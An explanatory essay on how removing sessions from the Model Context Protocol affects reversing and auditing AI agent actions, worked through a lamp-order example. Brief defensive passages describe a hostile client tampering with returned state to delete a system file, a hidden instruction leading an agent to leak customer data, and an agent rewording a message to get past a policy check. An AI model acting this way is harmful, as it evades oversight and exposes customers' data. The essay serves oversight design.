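# Keeping AI agent actions reversible and auditable when tool protocols carry no session state

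## What does it mean to reverse or audit an agent's action?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and other software carries them out, for instance by reading files, moving money or sending messages. Reversing an action means restoring whatever it changed, or at least compensating for the change. Auditing an action means using records to establish what happened and who was responsible. Database engineers have worked on both problems since the 1970s, mostly for software whose steps a programmer had written in advance. An agent chooses its steps as it runs, and many of them change systems that belong to other companies.

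### How a sentence becomes a payment

A language model on its own produces text. It becomes an agent when a surrounding program gives it a list of tools, each with a name, a description and an input format, and acts on what it writes. As Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains, the model only writes a structured request, and the developer's code performs the operation and adds the result to the conversation. The model may then write another request, and the loop continues until it produces a final answer. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, use "agent" only for systems that carry out multi-step plans with observable side effects, which excludes a chatbot answering a single question.

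A tool call is an agent's request that a program outside the model do something. Many tool calls travel over the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting models to tools. MCP's maintainers reported in their July release post (Model Context Protocol, 2026) that its main software kits get close to half a billion downloads a month. In MCP, the host is the application that runs the model, the client is the part of the host that sends requests, and the server is the program that offers the tools. According to the MCP architecture page, each client connects to exactly one server, the full conversation stays with the host, and no server should be able to see into another.

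Suppose an online shop uses an agent to process orders. When a customer orders a lamp for 120 dollars, the agent reserves one in the warehouse's stock system, charges the customer's card, books a courier and emails a confirmation. Each step goes through a different server.

To make the charge, the model writes a request that names a tool, say `charge_card`, and gives the order number, the card on file and the amount. The host checks the request against its own rules and may show it to an employee, since the tools page of the Model Context Protocol says a human should always be able to deny a call. The client then sends the request to the payment server, which checks the inputs and contacts the card processor, a separate company with its own database. The processor collects the money through the card network, writes a row for the payment and returns a payment identifier. The server sends the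 identifier back through the client to the host. The model has no information that the charge went through until the host adds the identifier to the conversation.

### Three kinds of state

Engineers use the word "state" for three different things along this path.

The model's context is the text it reads: its instructions, the customer's order, and the requests and results so far. Zhai and colleagues count this context as part of the agent's "epistemic state" and observe that one can always roll it back by cutting the text off at an earlier point.

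A session is a series of exchanges that a protocol marks with a shared identifier so that a server can connect one request with earlier ones. MCP had sessions until its 28 July 2026 revision removed them. In the previous version, the server issued an identifier at the start and the client attached it to every later request (Model Context Protocol, 2026, release-candidate post).

The stock count, the payment row, the courier's booking and the mail server's copy of the message are the services' records. They are part of what Zhai and colleagues call the "world state", which an agent can only partly roll back.

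Suppose the host crashes just after the charge and loses the whole conversation. The payment row remains, and the customer has still been charged 120 dollars. If the protocol version has sessions and the session is deleted too, the payment server can no longer identify which requests belonged together. The card processor loses nothing, because it never took part in the session. But the agent has lost its record of what it did, so if it restarts with the order still open, it may well charge the card again.

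Servers can also keep their own records, with or without a session. For example, an MCP server may store a shopping basket and return a handle, an identifier that the model passes back in later calls. If the host then loses the conversation, the basket is still on the server, but the agent no longer has its handle.

### Restoration, compensation and effects that stay

An effect is a change that a tool call makes outside the model. Looking up the lamp's price has no effect worth reversing. All four steps of the order have effects worth reversing, but they differ in how fully they can be reversed.

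The reservation can be undone by restoration, which means returning the affected state to exactly what it was before. The warehouse had ten lamps available, the agent's call reduced that to nine, and releasing the reservation makes it ten again. This works as long as nothing else depended on the count in the meantime. If the shop turned away another customer because the reserved lamp was unavailable, releasing the reservation restores the count but does not recover the lost sale.

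The charge allows only compensation, a new action that counteracts an earlier one without erasing it. A refund returns the 120 dollars, but the card statement shows both transactions, and the customer went without the money for some days. The idea is much older than computing. In *The Transaction Concept* (1981), Gray recalled the bookkeepers' rule that one never alters the books: whoever finds an error annotates it and adds a compensating entry. Gray took the same view of databases, where only a further change can alter a completed one. Gray still held this view in The Register's *Deconstructing databases with Jim Gray* (2006). "You really can't undo the transaction", Gray said there; one can only run a new one that reverses the old effects as well as possible.

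Suppose instead that the agent sends the confirmation email, which includes the customer's home address, to a stranger who reads it. The shop can apologise and ask the stranger to delete the message, but it cannot undo the disclosure. This effect is irreversible because no available action restores the earlier state or adequately compensates for its loss. In his paper, Gray calls actions that nobody can undo "real" and gives cash dispensers and airplane wings as examples.

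A tool's name does not determine which of these applies. Zhai and colleagues list a sent email as compensable, because a correction can follow it, and a settled financial transaction as irreversible. In the lamp order, the email is irreversible and the payment is compensable. Both classifications fit their test, which is whether the result is acceptable to the user afterwards, because the answer depends on the case. A second email can correct a wrong delivery date but not a leaked address. A card payment is easy to compensate while the processor offers refunds, but much harder once the money has gone somewhere that does not.

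### Why one transaction cannot cover the order

A single database offers a stronger remedy, the transaction, which PostgreSQL's *Transactions* defines as several steps bundled into one all-or-nothing operation. If a failure prevents the transaction from completing, none of the steps affects the database, and other users never see the intermediate states. Gray traced the idea to contract law, where the parties negotiate until a single act, such as a signature or a handshake, makes the deal binding. In a database, that act is the commit, and until then the system keeps what it needs to restore the old values. If the shop held stock, payments, courier bookings and outgoing mail in one database, a failure at the courier step would undo both the reservation and the charge.

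But different companies hold those records. A transaction can in principle span several databases using two-phase commit. A coordinating program first asks every participant to prepare its change and hold it, then tells them to commit only if all of them agree. In *Life Beyond Distributed Transactions*, Pat Helland, a longtime builder of transaction systems, explains why application developers rarely do this. One failed machine can leave all the others waiting, and real applications have to cross trust boundaries and incompatible platforms.

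Both objections apply to the lamp. The card processor would have to let a shop's software put part of its ledger on hold until a courier's booking system answered, and the courier would have to accept the same arrangement from thousands of shops. Reliability would also suffer. Helland compares this to an airplane that needs all its engines to fly, so that each added engine makes it less dependable. If each of four services is up 99.9 percent of the time and they fail independently, all four are up together only about 99.6 percent of the time, so the shop would be unable to complete orders about four times as often as any one service is down. Email is harder still, because once the recipient's mail provider has accepted a message, the sender has no dependable way to call it back, and the sending mail server can no longer put it on hold.

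MCP does not change this. Its tools page mentions that a server might keep a database transaction open across several calls under a handle, but such a transaction covers only the databases behind that server. Each step of the order therefore commits separately. If the courier has no van available after the charge, the shop has a reserved lamp, 120 dollars of the customer's money and no delivery. A person or program then has to decide whether to continue the order or undo it, and needs to know exactly which steps were completed.

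### What an auditor has to find out

An auditor needs the same knowledge, but later and usually with less evidence. If the customer disputes the charge a month afterwards, the auditor has to establish five things, and no single party has all the answers.

| Question | For the disputed charge | Where the answer should be |
|---|---|---|
| Who asked? | The customer's order, or an employee's instruction | The host |
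| What did the agent attempt? | A charge of 120 dollars to a particular card, including any failed tries | The host and the payment server |
| What happened? | The processor took 120 dollars, once or more than once | The card processor |
| Under whose authority? | A permission that covered this card and this amount | The system that grants permissions |
| What did anyone reverse? | A full refund, a partial one or none | The card processor, with the reason at the shop |

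Failed attempts are an important part of an audit record. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that tries to send an email, is stopped by a policy check, rewrites the message and gets a person's approval on the second attempt. An auditor whose log holds only the final email cannot distinguish this from a successful first attempt, or from an agent that kept rewording the message until something got through.

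Authority is usually the hardest of the five to establish. Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026) point out in *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* that conventional logs contain entries such as "payment executed" with no clear link to anyone's approval. Valid credentials do not supply that link. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) uses the term "attribution gap" for calls that are properly authenticated at every hop but cannot be traced to any task that a human authorized.

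*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) gives a teaching case in which a firm states that a person approves every external email. The firm's agent sends a document to a press address after a user clicks a confirmation in the chat window. The mail gateway recorded the delivery and the agent's log recorded the click, but the authorization server, which issues the permissions the firm's policy requires, has no record of a grant for that recipient and attachment. If the server's log is complete, this one email shows that the firm broke its policy. An auditor with only the agent's log would have seen a confirmation and might have checked no further.

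An auditor cannot always work out later, even from a detailed log, whose authority an agent acted under. *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* (2026) shows that the same observed events can fit two different assignments of actions to delegated tasks. If a sales manager and a returns clerk both set the order-desk agent to work on the same afternoon, an auditor may not be able to tell from a list of its calls whose task a given charge served. The software therefore has to record whose task each call serves when the call runs.

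Existing lists of what a log should contain cover these questions unevenly. The audit control AU-3, from the security catalogue of the US standards institute NIST, requires the type, time, place, source and outcome of an event and the identities involved, but nothing about authority or reversal, according to the version in Tarleton State University's *AU-3*. A draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), *AI-Auth* (2026), goes further and requires the user on whose behalf the agent acts, the authorization decision and any "remediation". But remediation in the draft chiefly means restricting the agent's access, for example by discarding its credentials, rather than undoing the effects of its action, for example by issuing a refund. Zhao and colleagues find that the minimum fields in a later version of the draft include the action requested but omit the arguments that set its effect,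 such as the recipient of an email.

### Why each needs the other

For the charge, those arguments are the card and the amount. An auditor can learn from the entry "charge_card, permitted, 14:02" that the agent requested a charge, but an employee can't issue a refund from that entry alone. The employee also needs the payment identifier, the amount, and confirmation that nobody has already refunded the payment.

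A record can also disappear while the action's effect remains, for example through careless use of transactions. Helland describes a program that sends a message in the middle of a transaction that then fails. The database removes every trace of the attempt, leaving "no memory of causing something to happen". At the order desk, the shop would lose its own row for the courier booking, but the van would still arrive.

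The reversal needs a record as much as the action did. After a perfect restoration, the stock count is back to ten, and nobody can tell from the count that the stock was ever reserved or released. Compensation that goes unrecorded may be repeated. If the agent refunds the 120 dollars and the shop's log has no entry for it, the employee who takes the customer's call the next morning sees only the charge and may try to issue another refund.

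## What did the Model Context Protocol remove when it dropped sessions?

The revision of 28 July 2026 removed MCP's opening handshake between client and server, along with the session identifier that linked later requests to that handshake. The maintainers settled each change in a Specification Enhancement Proposal (SEP). SEP-2575 removed the handshake and SEP-2567 removed the session. A third proposal, SEP-2322, changed how a server asks the user for input in the middle of a call, because the old method required the server to keep track of the unfinished call.

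### The same charge before and after

Under the previous revision, of 25 November 2025, the order desk's client had to complete a handshake before it could ask the payment server to charge a card. It sent an `initialize` request with the protocol version it wanted, its own name and version, and its capabilities, meaning the optional features it could handle. The server replied with its own details and sometimes a session identifier, in a header called `Mcp-Session-Id`, and the client then confirmed. Vaswani (2026) points out in *Migrate Sessions to Stateless Requests with MCP 2026-07-28* that the handshake was compulsory, but the specification let each implementation decide whether to issue an identifier.

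Under the July revision the client can send the charge straight away:

```
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1
Mcp-Name: charge_card
Mcp-Method: tools/call
MCP-Protocol-Version: 2026-07-28

{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 7, "method": "tools/call",
 "params": {
   "name": "charge_card",
   "arguments": {"order": "A-1001", "amount_usd": 120},
   "_meta": {
     "io.modelcontextprotocol/protocolVersion": "2026-07-28",
     "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientCapabilities": {"elicitation": {}},
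     "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientInfo":
       {"name": "order-desk", "version": "1.0"}}}}
```

The `_meta` block holds the information that the client and server used to agree on once, during the handshake. The `elicitation` entry means this client can ask a user questions on a server's behalf.

| Item | 25 November 2025 | 28 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Messages before the first tool call | `initialize`, the server's reply, a confirmation | None; the client may call `server/discover` if it wants the server's details first |
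| Protocol version | Agreed in the handshake | On every request, in a header and in the body |
| Client capabilities | Sent in the handshake | Required on every request |
| Client name and version | Sent in the handshake | Recommended on every request |
| Session identifier | On every later request, if the server issued one | None |
| Tool name and arguments | In the body | In the body, with the tool name repeated in a header |

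Because the tool name is repeated in the header, a gateway (a program that filters traffic in front of the server) can decide how to handle a request without reading its body. *The 2026-07-28 MCP Specification Release Candidate* (Model Context Protocol, 2026) requires servers to reject requests whose headers and body don't match. Without that rule, a client could get past a gateway by naming a harmless price lookup in the header and `charge_card` in the body.

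If the server does not support the requested version, it returns an error listing the versions it does support, and the client retries with one of them. The server also has to check the client's credentials on every request because there is no earlier handshake to rely on.

The client's name is less dependable than the other fields. The text of SEP-2575 preserved by Model Context Protocol required the name, but the final rules in Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* only recommend it. Even when a client sends it, the name identifies the software, not the employee or task behind the call.

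### Why the maintainers removed sessions

Most of the reasons for dropping sessions concern the difficulty of running servers. A busy service runs several identical copies of its MCP server, and a load balancer spreads incoming requests over them. If copy A holds the session, copy B lacks the history it needs to handle the client's next request. The operator then has to route each client to the same copy every time, which loads the copies unevenly, or connect all of them to a shared session store. If copy A crashes, its sessions are usually lost. SEP-2575 describes how the client then has to notice the failure, connect to another copy and repeat the whole handshake.

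Sessions also prevented clients from caching tool lists. A client gets a server's list of tools by calling `tools/list`, and under the old rules that list could change during a session. *Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles* (Alexander, 2026), the text of SEP-2567, gives the example of a database server that lists its `query` tool only after the model has called `connect_database`. Few servers did this, but clients had no way to detect which ones did, so they had to fetch every list again in every session. The number of requests grew quickly when an agent split a task among subagents. With 20 subagents and five servers, the client fetched 100 lists when five would have been enough.

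The July revision forbids lists that vary by connection or change as a side effect of another call. Lists can still vary with the user's permissions and change when the operator installs a new version. The database server now has to list `query` from the start and have it take the `connection_id` that `connect_database` returns.

Alexander's remaining objection is that a session imposes one scope on everything inside it. Suppose an agent sends several subagents to research products for a single order. They should all add to one shopping basket, but each needs its own browser because they are visiting different sites at the same time. If the subagents share their parent's session, they share the basket as intended, but they also share the browser, so each keeps navigating away from pages the others are reading. If each subagent gets its own session, the browsers no longer interfere, but the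 order is split across several baskets. If the basket and browsers have their own identifiers instead, the parent can create one basket and pass its identifier to all the subagents, and each subagent can create its own browser.

Removing the handshake had already dealt with load balancing, as Alexander acknowledges, so the case for removing sessions altogether, rather than making them optional, rests on the other points. Alexander argues that even optional sessions would prevent caching, because the client still could not tell in advance which servers used them. That isn't quite decisive, because a server could have declared in its reply to `server/discover` that its lists never vary. The problem of scope is harder to answer. So is the fact that hosts never agreed on when a session begins or ends, which meant that a server's developer who tied a basket to the session could not know how long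 the basket would last.

### How handles take over

Servers can still keep a basket between calls by giving the agent a handle for it. In Alexander's example, adapted here to the lamp, the steps are:

1. The model requests `create_basket`. The server stores an empty basket and returns a `basket_id`, `bsk_a1b2c3`.
2. The host adds this result to the model's context.
3. The model requests `add_item` with two arguments, `basket_id: bsk_a1b2c3` and `sku: lamp`. The server looks up the basket and adds the lamp.
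4. The model requests `checkout` with the same `basket_id`.

Each of these requests can go to a different copy of the server, provided all the copies can reach the storage that holds the baskets. The operator no longer needs a shared store for sessions but may well need one for baskets.

The pattern was common before the revision. GitHub's MCP server returns a number when an agent opens a pull request (a proposed code change), and the agent uses that number to read, update or merge it. A handle also has an advantage over a session identifier because it appears in the conversation. A host that saves a conversation saves its handles too, so when a user reopens the conversation the next day, the model can carry on with the same basket. The client kept the session identifier separately, and Alexander reports that almost no clients used it to resume a session.

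Because handles are visible, they also end up in chat logs, in the instructions an agent writes for its subagents and in text that people copy to colleagues. This should do little harm on a server that authenticates its users. Alexander advises checking on every call whether the user may use the basket, much as Google checks who may open a document even though its identifier is in the web address. Session identifiers needed the same check, but the session manager in MCP's Python kit accepted any authenticated user who presented a valid identifier, so one user could take over another's session.

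A server without authentication can check only the handle, so anyone who has the handle can use the basket. For such servers, Alexander recommends handles with a limited lifetime and at least 128 bits of randomness from a cryptographically secure source. A program making a billion guesses a second would need about 5 × 10²¹ years on average to find a particular 128-bit value. The sample handle `bsk_a1b2c3` is far weaker. If its last six characters are hexadecimal digits, only about 17 million handles are possible, and a program making a thousand guesses a second would try them all in under five hours. One of the formats Alexander suggests, the random identifier UUIDv4, has only 122 random bits because the other six are fixed, but this makes no practical difference.

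Handles outlast connections, so a server needs some other way to decide when to delete a basket. Alexander suggests stating the policy in the description of `create_basket`, because the model reads tool descriptions but does not normally see the server's other documentation. The description could say, for example, that baskets expire after 24 hours without use. If a call fails because the basket has expired, an error such as "basket bsk_a1b2c3 has expired" lets the model create a new one, while "invalid argument" tends to make it repeat the failing call.

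An agent can also lose a handle through compaction. When a conversation grows too long for the model, many hosts replace the older part with a summary. If the summary omits `bsk_a1b2c3`, the agent loses the handle just as it would if the host lost the whole conversation. A tool that lists the user's baskets would let the model find it again, but servers do not have to offer one. Alexander replies that compaction threatens any long task, since a model could equally forget what was in a basket tied to a session. But the model has to supply a handle itself, whereas the client software attached the session identifier. With a session, a model that had forgotten everything could still request the basket's contents for as long as the session lasted.

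Hosts can't easily protect against this because MCP does not mark handles. The handle `bsk_a1b2c3` is a plain string like `lamp`, first in a result and later in an argument. People and models infer from names and descriptions that the `basket_id` from one tool belongs in another. No field identifies which strings a program should keep when it shortens a conversation, or which logged calls concerned the same basket. As future work, Alexander proposes a label for fields that contain handles, but the Model Context Protocol roadmap updated on 16 November 2026 does not list one among its planned deliverables.

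### How a server asks a question in mid-call

Some calls can't finish until the user answers a question. Suppose the shop's payment server requires an employee to confirm any charge above 100 dollars. The MCP term for such a request for user input is "elicitation."

*Multi Round-Trip Requests* (Roth and McCaffrey, 2026), the text of SEP-2322, describes the earlier process. Copy A of the server received the client's call, kept the connection open and sent the question back over it. The client returned the employee's answer as a separate request, which the load balancer might deliver to copy B. Copy A then needed some way to detect that the answer had arrived. It also had to stay in memory until then, and the employee might take days to answer or never answer.

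Now the server ends the call by returning a result of type `input_required`. The result contains the question and, if the server needs it, a string called `requestState` that records the progress of the work. The client asks the employee the question, then sends the original call again with the same tool and arguments, the employee's answer and an exact copy of `requestState`. It gives the new request a new identifier because the protocol treats the two requests as independent. Any copy of the server can handle the second request because it contains everything the server needs.

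This changes how a developer has to write the tool. Previously, the code could do some work, pause for the answer and continue from the same line. Now the server's function ends when it returns the question and starts again from the first line when the answer arrives, as Model Context Protocol's *Multi-Round-Trip Results* explains for the Ruby kit.

Suppose a `charge_card` tool charges the card and then asks where to send the receipt. The first call charges 120 dollars and returns the question. When the client sends the call again with an email address, the function starts from the top and charges the customer another 120 dollars. If the tool asked two such questions one after the other, it would charge three times. Servers are also not allowed to assume that the client will come back. If the employee closed the window without answering, the shop would have taken the money without returning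 a final result.

The safe order is to ask for everything first and act last:

```
charge_card(order, amount, answers):
    if answers has no entry for "confirm":
        return input_required("Charge 120 dollars for this order?")
    if the employee declined:
        return "cancelled"
    charge the card
    return the payment identifier
```

The server could note in `requestState` that it has already made the charge, but this would stop the second run from repeating it only if the first response reaches the client. If the connection breaks and the response is lost, the client has no state to send back, and its next attempt looks like a new charge.

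The rule still applies when a tool serves older clients. When a client on an earlier revision calls a tool written in the new style, the TypeScript and Ruby SDKs send the question the old way and then run the function again from the start.

### Why the returned state needs protection

The client holds `requestState` between the two calls, and the server's operator may have no reason to trust whoever runs the client. Körbächer (2026), in *Designing requestState for Multi Round-Trip Requests*, gives the example of a tool that deletes files. The server asks for confirmation and returns a state equivalent to "step 1, delete files a, b and c". A hostile client changes the step to 2 and replaces the three names with `/etc/passwd`, a system file that lists user accounts, before sending the state back. The server resumes at step 2, which is meant to run only after the user has agreed, and deletes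 the wrong file without confirmation.

Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* therefore requires servers to treat the returned string as if an attacker had written it. If the string can influence permissions, access to resources or business logic, the server must be able to detect changes to it. Servers commonly do this by computing a short code from the state and a secret key, then sending the code with the state. A client that alters the state cannot produce a matching code without the key, and the server must reject a request whose code does not match.

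An unaltered state can still be misused if another user submits it or the same user attaches it to a different call. The specification recommends that the protected part include the user's identity, a short expiry time and a digest (a short value computed from the contents) of the original request. An employee's confirmation of a 120-dollar charge then won't work for a 1,200-dollar charge. It could still work twice for 120 dollars, because none of these checks detects reuse. A server that must accept a state only once, as with payments, has to keep its own record of the states already used.

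The code also doesn't protect against a state that was wrong when the server issued it. Model Context Protocol's *input_required*, part of the TypeScript kit's documentation, warns against writing "confirmed" into the state while the question is still open. The client could return that state without asking anyone, and the server would accept its own valid signature as proof of consent.

How much of this a developer gets by default depends on the kit. The TypeScript kit supplies the signing functions but leaves protection off until the developer turns it on. The standard server in the Python kit encrypts the state by default, with a key that each process generates at startup, according to Model Context Protocol's *Multi-round-trip requests*. This works for a single process. With several copies behind a load balancer, a second request that reaches a different copy fails and the client has to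 start over, unless the operator has given all the copies the same key. The default therefore brings back the dependence on one particular copy that the revision was meant to end, although the result is a refused request rather than an unconfirmed charge.

None of these measures covers the employee's answer. The "yes" arrives in a field that the client fills in, and the sample client in the Python documentation fills it in without involving a person. The payment server can establish that the client reported a confirmation, but not that an employee gave one. The earlier revision had the same weakness.

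### Which revision is in use

The July revision is still the latest. The maintainers had planned another for December 2026 but now aim for 30 March 2027, according to their November roadmap.

Model Context Protocol's *The 2026-07-28 Specification* (2026) announced that the official kits for TypeScript, Python, Go and C# all supported the new revision on the day of its release. Amazon and Cloudflare also supported it in their agent platforms. It is much less clear how many running servers have switched. Download counts do not settle this, because some of the kits also work with older revisions.

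The new revision dropped sessions without a transition period, although the maintainers will keep several other outgoing features for at least a year. But nobody has to switch off the old revision. Alexander planned for servers that depend on sessions to stay on it until their developers had converted them to handles, and for clients that support both revisions to use whichever one the server supports. *Migrate to the MCP 2026-07-28 Spec* (Tiwari, 2026), a guide updated in November, reports that the breakage in practice came from older clients calling servers that had dropped the old revision, and it advises operators of public servers to keep that revision running. The order desk's host may therefore send self-contained requests to the payment server while still opening a session with the courier's server.

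## What oversight is lost when servers forget earlier calls?

Under the July revision, a server still receives every request, but a request no longer has to carry anything linking it to earlier ones. *Governance as Infrastructure* (Nwodo and Garg, 2026) lists four things that developers often took from the session: the caller's identity, the permissions already granted, the grouping of calls into one task, and an owner for work in progress. Nobody designed sessions for oversight, so the loss varies considerably between deployments.

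No single session ever covered the whole lamp order, because the agent had a separate session with each server. Only the host recorded all four steps together, and it still does. Removing sessions affects what servers and gateways can determine without the host, which matters when the host has crashed or an auditor does not want to rely on the host's records alone.

### Grouping calls into one activity

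Suppose the payment server can also look up customers and email receipts, and that it runs as two copies, A and B. At 14:02 the agent calls `get_customer` for customer C-482, and the load balancer sends the request to copy A. The result includes the customer's home address. At 14:03 the agent calls `send_receipt` for order A-1001, and this request goes to copy B. At the time, the agent is working on different orders for two employees under the order desk's shared account.

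| Whose records | What they contain | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Copy A | The lookup, the account and the time | Whether an email followed |
| Copy B | The receipt, its recipient, the account and the time | Whether a lookup came first |
| The server's operator, with both logs | Both calls and their arguments | Whether both calls served the same order |
| A gateway in front of both copies | Both calls, with their arguments if it reads request bodies | Whether both calls served the same order |
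| The host | Both calls and the conversation that led to them | What the server did beyond the results it returned |

Under the previous revision, both requests would have carried the same session identifier if the server had issued one and the client had kept its session open. The operator could have found the pair by searching the logs for that identifier. Now the operator has only the account name, which also matches the other employee's order, and two timestamps a minute apart.

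Alexander advises servers that labelled their logs with the session identifier to replace it with the authenticated user or a correlation identifier on each request. The user is too broad a label for the order desk. A correlation identifier would work, and the July revision documents a standard format for one, called trace context, but clients don't have to send it. The server used to issue the label itself and now depends on the client's maker to provide it.

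Hugging Face, whose platform hosts more than 2,500 MCP servers, first ran its service without sessions, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *Stateless*, a write-up of a conference talk. This worked well, except that the company could not track which clients were making which calls, so it began using session identifiers for its usage statistics. Each request may now include the client's name, but this solves only part of the problem because the name does not distinguish between two people or two conversations using the same software.

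### What a gateway can still do

Siddique (2026), in *Verifiable Evidence at the MCP Boundary*, argues that a session combined with a "sticky" gateway, which always sends a client to the same copy of the server, made the whole interaction visible in at least one place. Now that any copy can take any request, Siddique writes, "no single component sees the full picture". This is true of the copies but not of a gateway that all the requests pass through first, since it still receives both the lookup and the receipt. That gateway has lost the label that marked the two calls as a pair.

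A company can therefore keep a complete list of calls at a gateway. Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway*, a design specification, has the gateway intercept every tool call and record every decision to allow, deny or alter one. Nwodo and Garg add that gateway records are useful even if the servers keep good logs, because servers can't log the denied calls that never reach them.

Rules that depend on the order of events are harder to keep. The shop might forbid its agent to email an outside address after reading private customer data, unless an employee approves, in case a malicious instruction hidden in a document has told the agent to leak the data. With sessions, a gateway could enforce the rule like this:

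1. The agent calls `get_customer`. The gateway forwards the call and stores the note "private data read" under the session identifier.
2. The agent calls `send_receipt` with an outside address.
3. The gateway looks up the session identifier, finds the note and asks an employee.

Without the identifier, the gateway has to store the note under something else. If it stores the note under the account, one morning lookup holds up receipts for everyone at the order desk until someone clears the note, and the shop will probably switch the rule off within a week. A trace identifier is narrower, but the client supplies it, so a faulty or hostile client could start a new trace between the lookup and the email, and the gateway would find no note.

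Sessions had the same weakness, because a client could always open a new one. A client that opened a new session for every call would have defeated the rule, even unintentionally. If the agent had read the data from one server and sent the email through another, neither server's session would have included both calls.

The host is the best place for such a rule because it can check the conversation before it sends anything. This suits a shop that runs its own host, but the operator of a public payment server can't control the hosts that call it and so has no good replacement.

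### Finding unfinished work

Some calls take too long for a single response. If the courier's depot needs ten minutes to confirm a van, the courier's server can return a task identifier at once, and the client then calls `tasks/get` until the booking is complete. The experimental version of this feature, in Model Context Protocol (2025), also let servers offer `tasks/list`. A host could use the list to find an unfinished booking after a crash, and an employee who wanted to stop the agent could use it to see what was still running.

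The July revision moved tasks into an optional extension and removed the task list. Chang and McCaffrey (2026) explain in *Tasks Extension* that a server must not show one caller another caller's tasks. A server can sort tasks by user if it authenticates its users. Otherwise, only the task identifiers protect the tasks, and a list would give those identifiers to anyone who asked. A session could have marked which tasks belonged together, but the maintainers were also removing sessions.

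This argument holds for servers without authentication, but the November 2025 rules already advised those servers not to offer a list. The rules also required servers that could identify callers to list only the caller's own tasks, so the removal took the list away from servers that could have provided it safely. Those servers can still offer an ordinary tool that lists a user's tasks, but a host cannot count on finding one.

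The client must now keep track of unfinished work, and Chang and McCaffrey recommend that it save task identifiers in durable storage. But it can't save an identifier it never receives. Suppose the courier's server creates the task and the connection breaks before the response gets through. Under the old rules, a server could let the client reconnect and collect the messages it had missed. According to Model Context Protocol's list of changes, the July revision removed this too, so the client has to send the call again as a new request. The first booking still goes ahead, and the shop has no standard way to find it.

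Cancellation leaves a smaller gap. The server must acknowledge a cancellation request but does not have to stop the work, so the task may still finish. The extension allows the client to delete all its stored data about the task as soon as it sends that request. A shop that wants to know whether the van is still coming should keep the task identifier until the server reports a final status.

### Tying later calls to a user

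A server that followed the old guidance loses little oversight when it forgets earlier calls. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* (2025) prohibited servers from using sessions for authentication and required servers that implemented authorization to verify every request. It also advised them to store session data under both the user ID and the session ID, so that a stolen session ID would be useless to anyone else.

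A server that checked the caller only at the handshake loses more oversight, and Nwodo and Garg warn that checking every call instead can cause delays. One task can involve dozens of calls, so the service that decides on permissions has to answer within milliseconds, and teams that find it too slow will fall back on one broad credential for everybody. The payment server's log would then record every charge under the order desk's account, with no employee's name.

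The tie has become weakest for long-running tasks. In *Zero Auth != Zero Trust* (2026), the security firm Mindgard compared Chang and McCaffrey's accepted proposal with the published extension. Mindgard reports that the proposal required servers to check, on every task-related request, that the client had permission to access the task. The published text omits that requirement but keeps the proposal's other three security points word for word. It also lets a server treat possession of the task identifier as sufficient proof of access.

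Suppose an employee pastes a log containing the courier's task identifier into a support ticket. Anyone who reads the ticket and can reach the courier's server could fetch the result, including the customer's address, or cancel the booking. The server would still comply with the extension if it allowed this. MCP's general rules require servers to validate access tokens, but Mindgard objects that a valid token only identifies the caller and doesn't show that the task belongs to them. The same rule also tells servers not to return data to unauthorized parties. A careful developer could read that as covering tasks, but one who follows the extension's own instructions might never add a check for who owns the task. Mindgard thinks the omission was accidental and has reported it to the maintainers.

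The November 2025 text also recommended that servers log the creation, completion and retrieval of tasks for auditing, with the caller's identity where available. The security section of the Model Context Protocol extension has no equivalent recommendation.

### Knowing when to clean up

Model Context Protocol's *Transports* (2025) advised clients to send the server a delete request when they had finished with a session. The stock server could treat this request as a sign that the agent had stopped work, and release any lamp it had reserved but not sold. The signal was unreliable because clients did not have to send it, and a client that ended its session after each call would have made the server release the lamp before the agent could charge the card.

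Alexander argues that servers already relied on time limits for this reason and can continue to. A time limit carries less information than a proper ending would, because after 30 minutes without a call, the stock server can't distinguish an abandoned order from an employee's lunch break. The shop can add a `release_reservation` tool for the agent to call when an order fails, but it still needs the time limit because a crashed host can't call the tool.

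### Log messages from the server

MCP also lets a server send log messages to the client during a call, such as "card network timed out, trying again". A client used to set the level of detail with a separate request, `logging/setLevel`. The July revision removed that request, so a client that wants log messages now has to ask for them on each call, and the server must not send any unless the client has asked for them on that call.

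The logging channel is now deprecated and could be removed as early as the first revision released on or after 28 July 2027, according to the registry of deprecated features (Model Context Protocol, 2026). In *Deprecate Roots, Sampling, and Logging*, Van Gent (2026) argues that ordinary logging tools do the job better and that the channel adds work for everyone who implements MCP. Local servers can write to their standard error output, and other servers can use OpenTelemetry, an open standard for collecting operational data from software. MCP itself has no replacement for the channel, according to the Python kit's documentation (Model Context Protocol, *Deprecated features*).

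Van Gent's replacements are probably an improvement for a server on the shop's own machines. But the courier's server sends its OpenTelemetry data to the courier's monitoring system, and the shop gets a copy only if the courier agrees to share one. The loss is modest for an auditor, since the courier always decided what to put in the messages. The shop's engineers may miss the messages more, because a warning about a timeout is often the first sign that a call went wrong.

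### How much was there to lose?

Alexander argues for removing sessions partly because of how clients used them. ChatGPT opened a new session for every tool call, and Claude.ai did the same until shortly before the proposal. Most desktop applications and code editors kept one session open from launch until the user quit, while web clients typically opened one per page load. Almost no client resumed a session after a disconnection. Grouping calls by session would have separated the customer lookup from the receipt in ChatGPT, and in most desktop applications would have grouped them with every other call to that server since launch.

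The evidence on single-call sessions is a server developer's bug report and a thread on OpenAI's developer forum. It shows that the behaviour occurred, but not how much traffic it affected.

Alexander also cites an automated survey of how many servers the change would break. A language model read the repositories of 1,000 randomly chosen open-source MCP servers and classified how each used the session identifier.

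| Use of the session identifier | Share of servers |
|---|---|
| No reference to it in the application | 90.0% |
| Standard connection-routing code from the TypeScript kit | 3.5% |
| Set up but never read | 2.8% |
| Application data stored under it | 2.5% |
| Routing by a proxy or gateway | 0.7% |
| Login data tied to it | 0.5% |

Only the last three rows, 3.7 percent in all, describe servers that used the identifier for their own purposes. This is good evidence that few developers would have to rewrite much, but weaker evidence about how much oversight would be lost.

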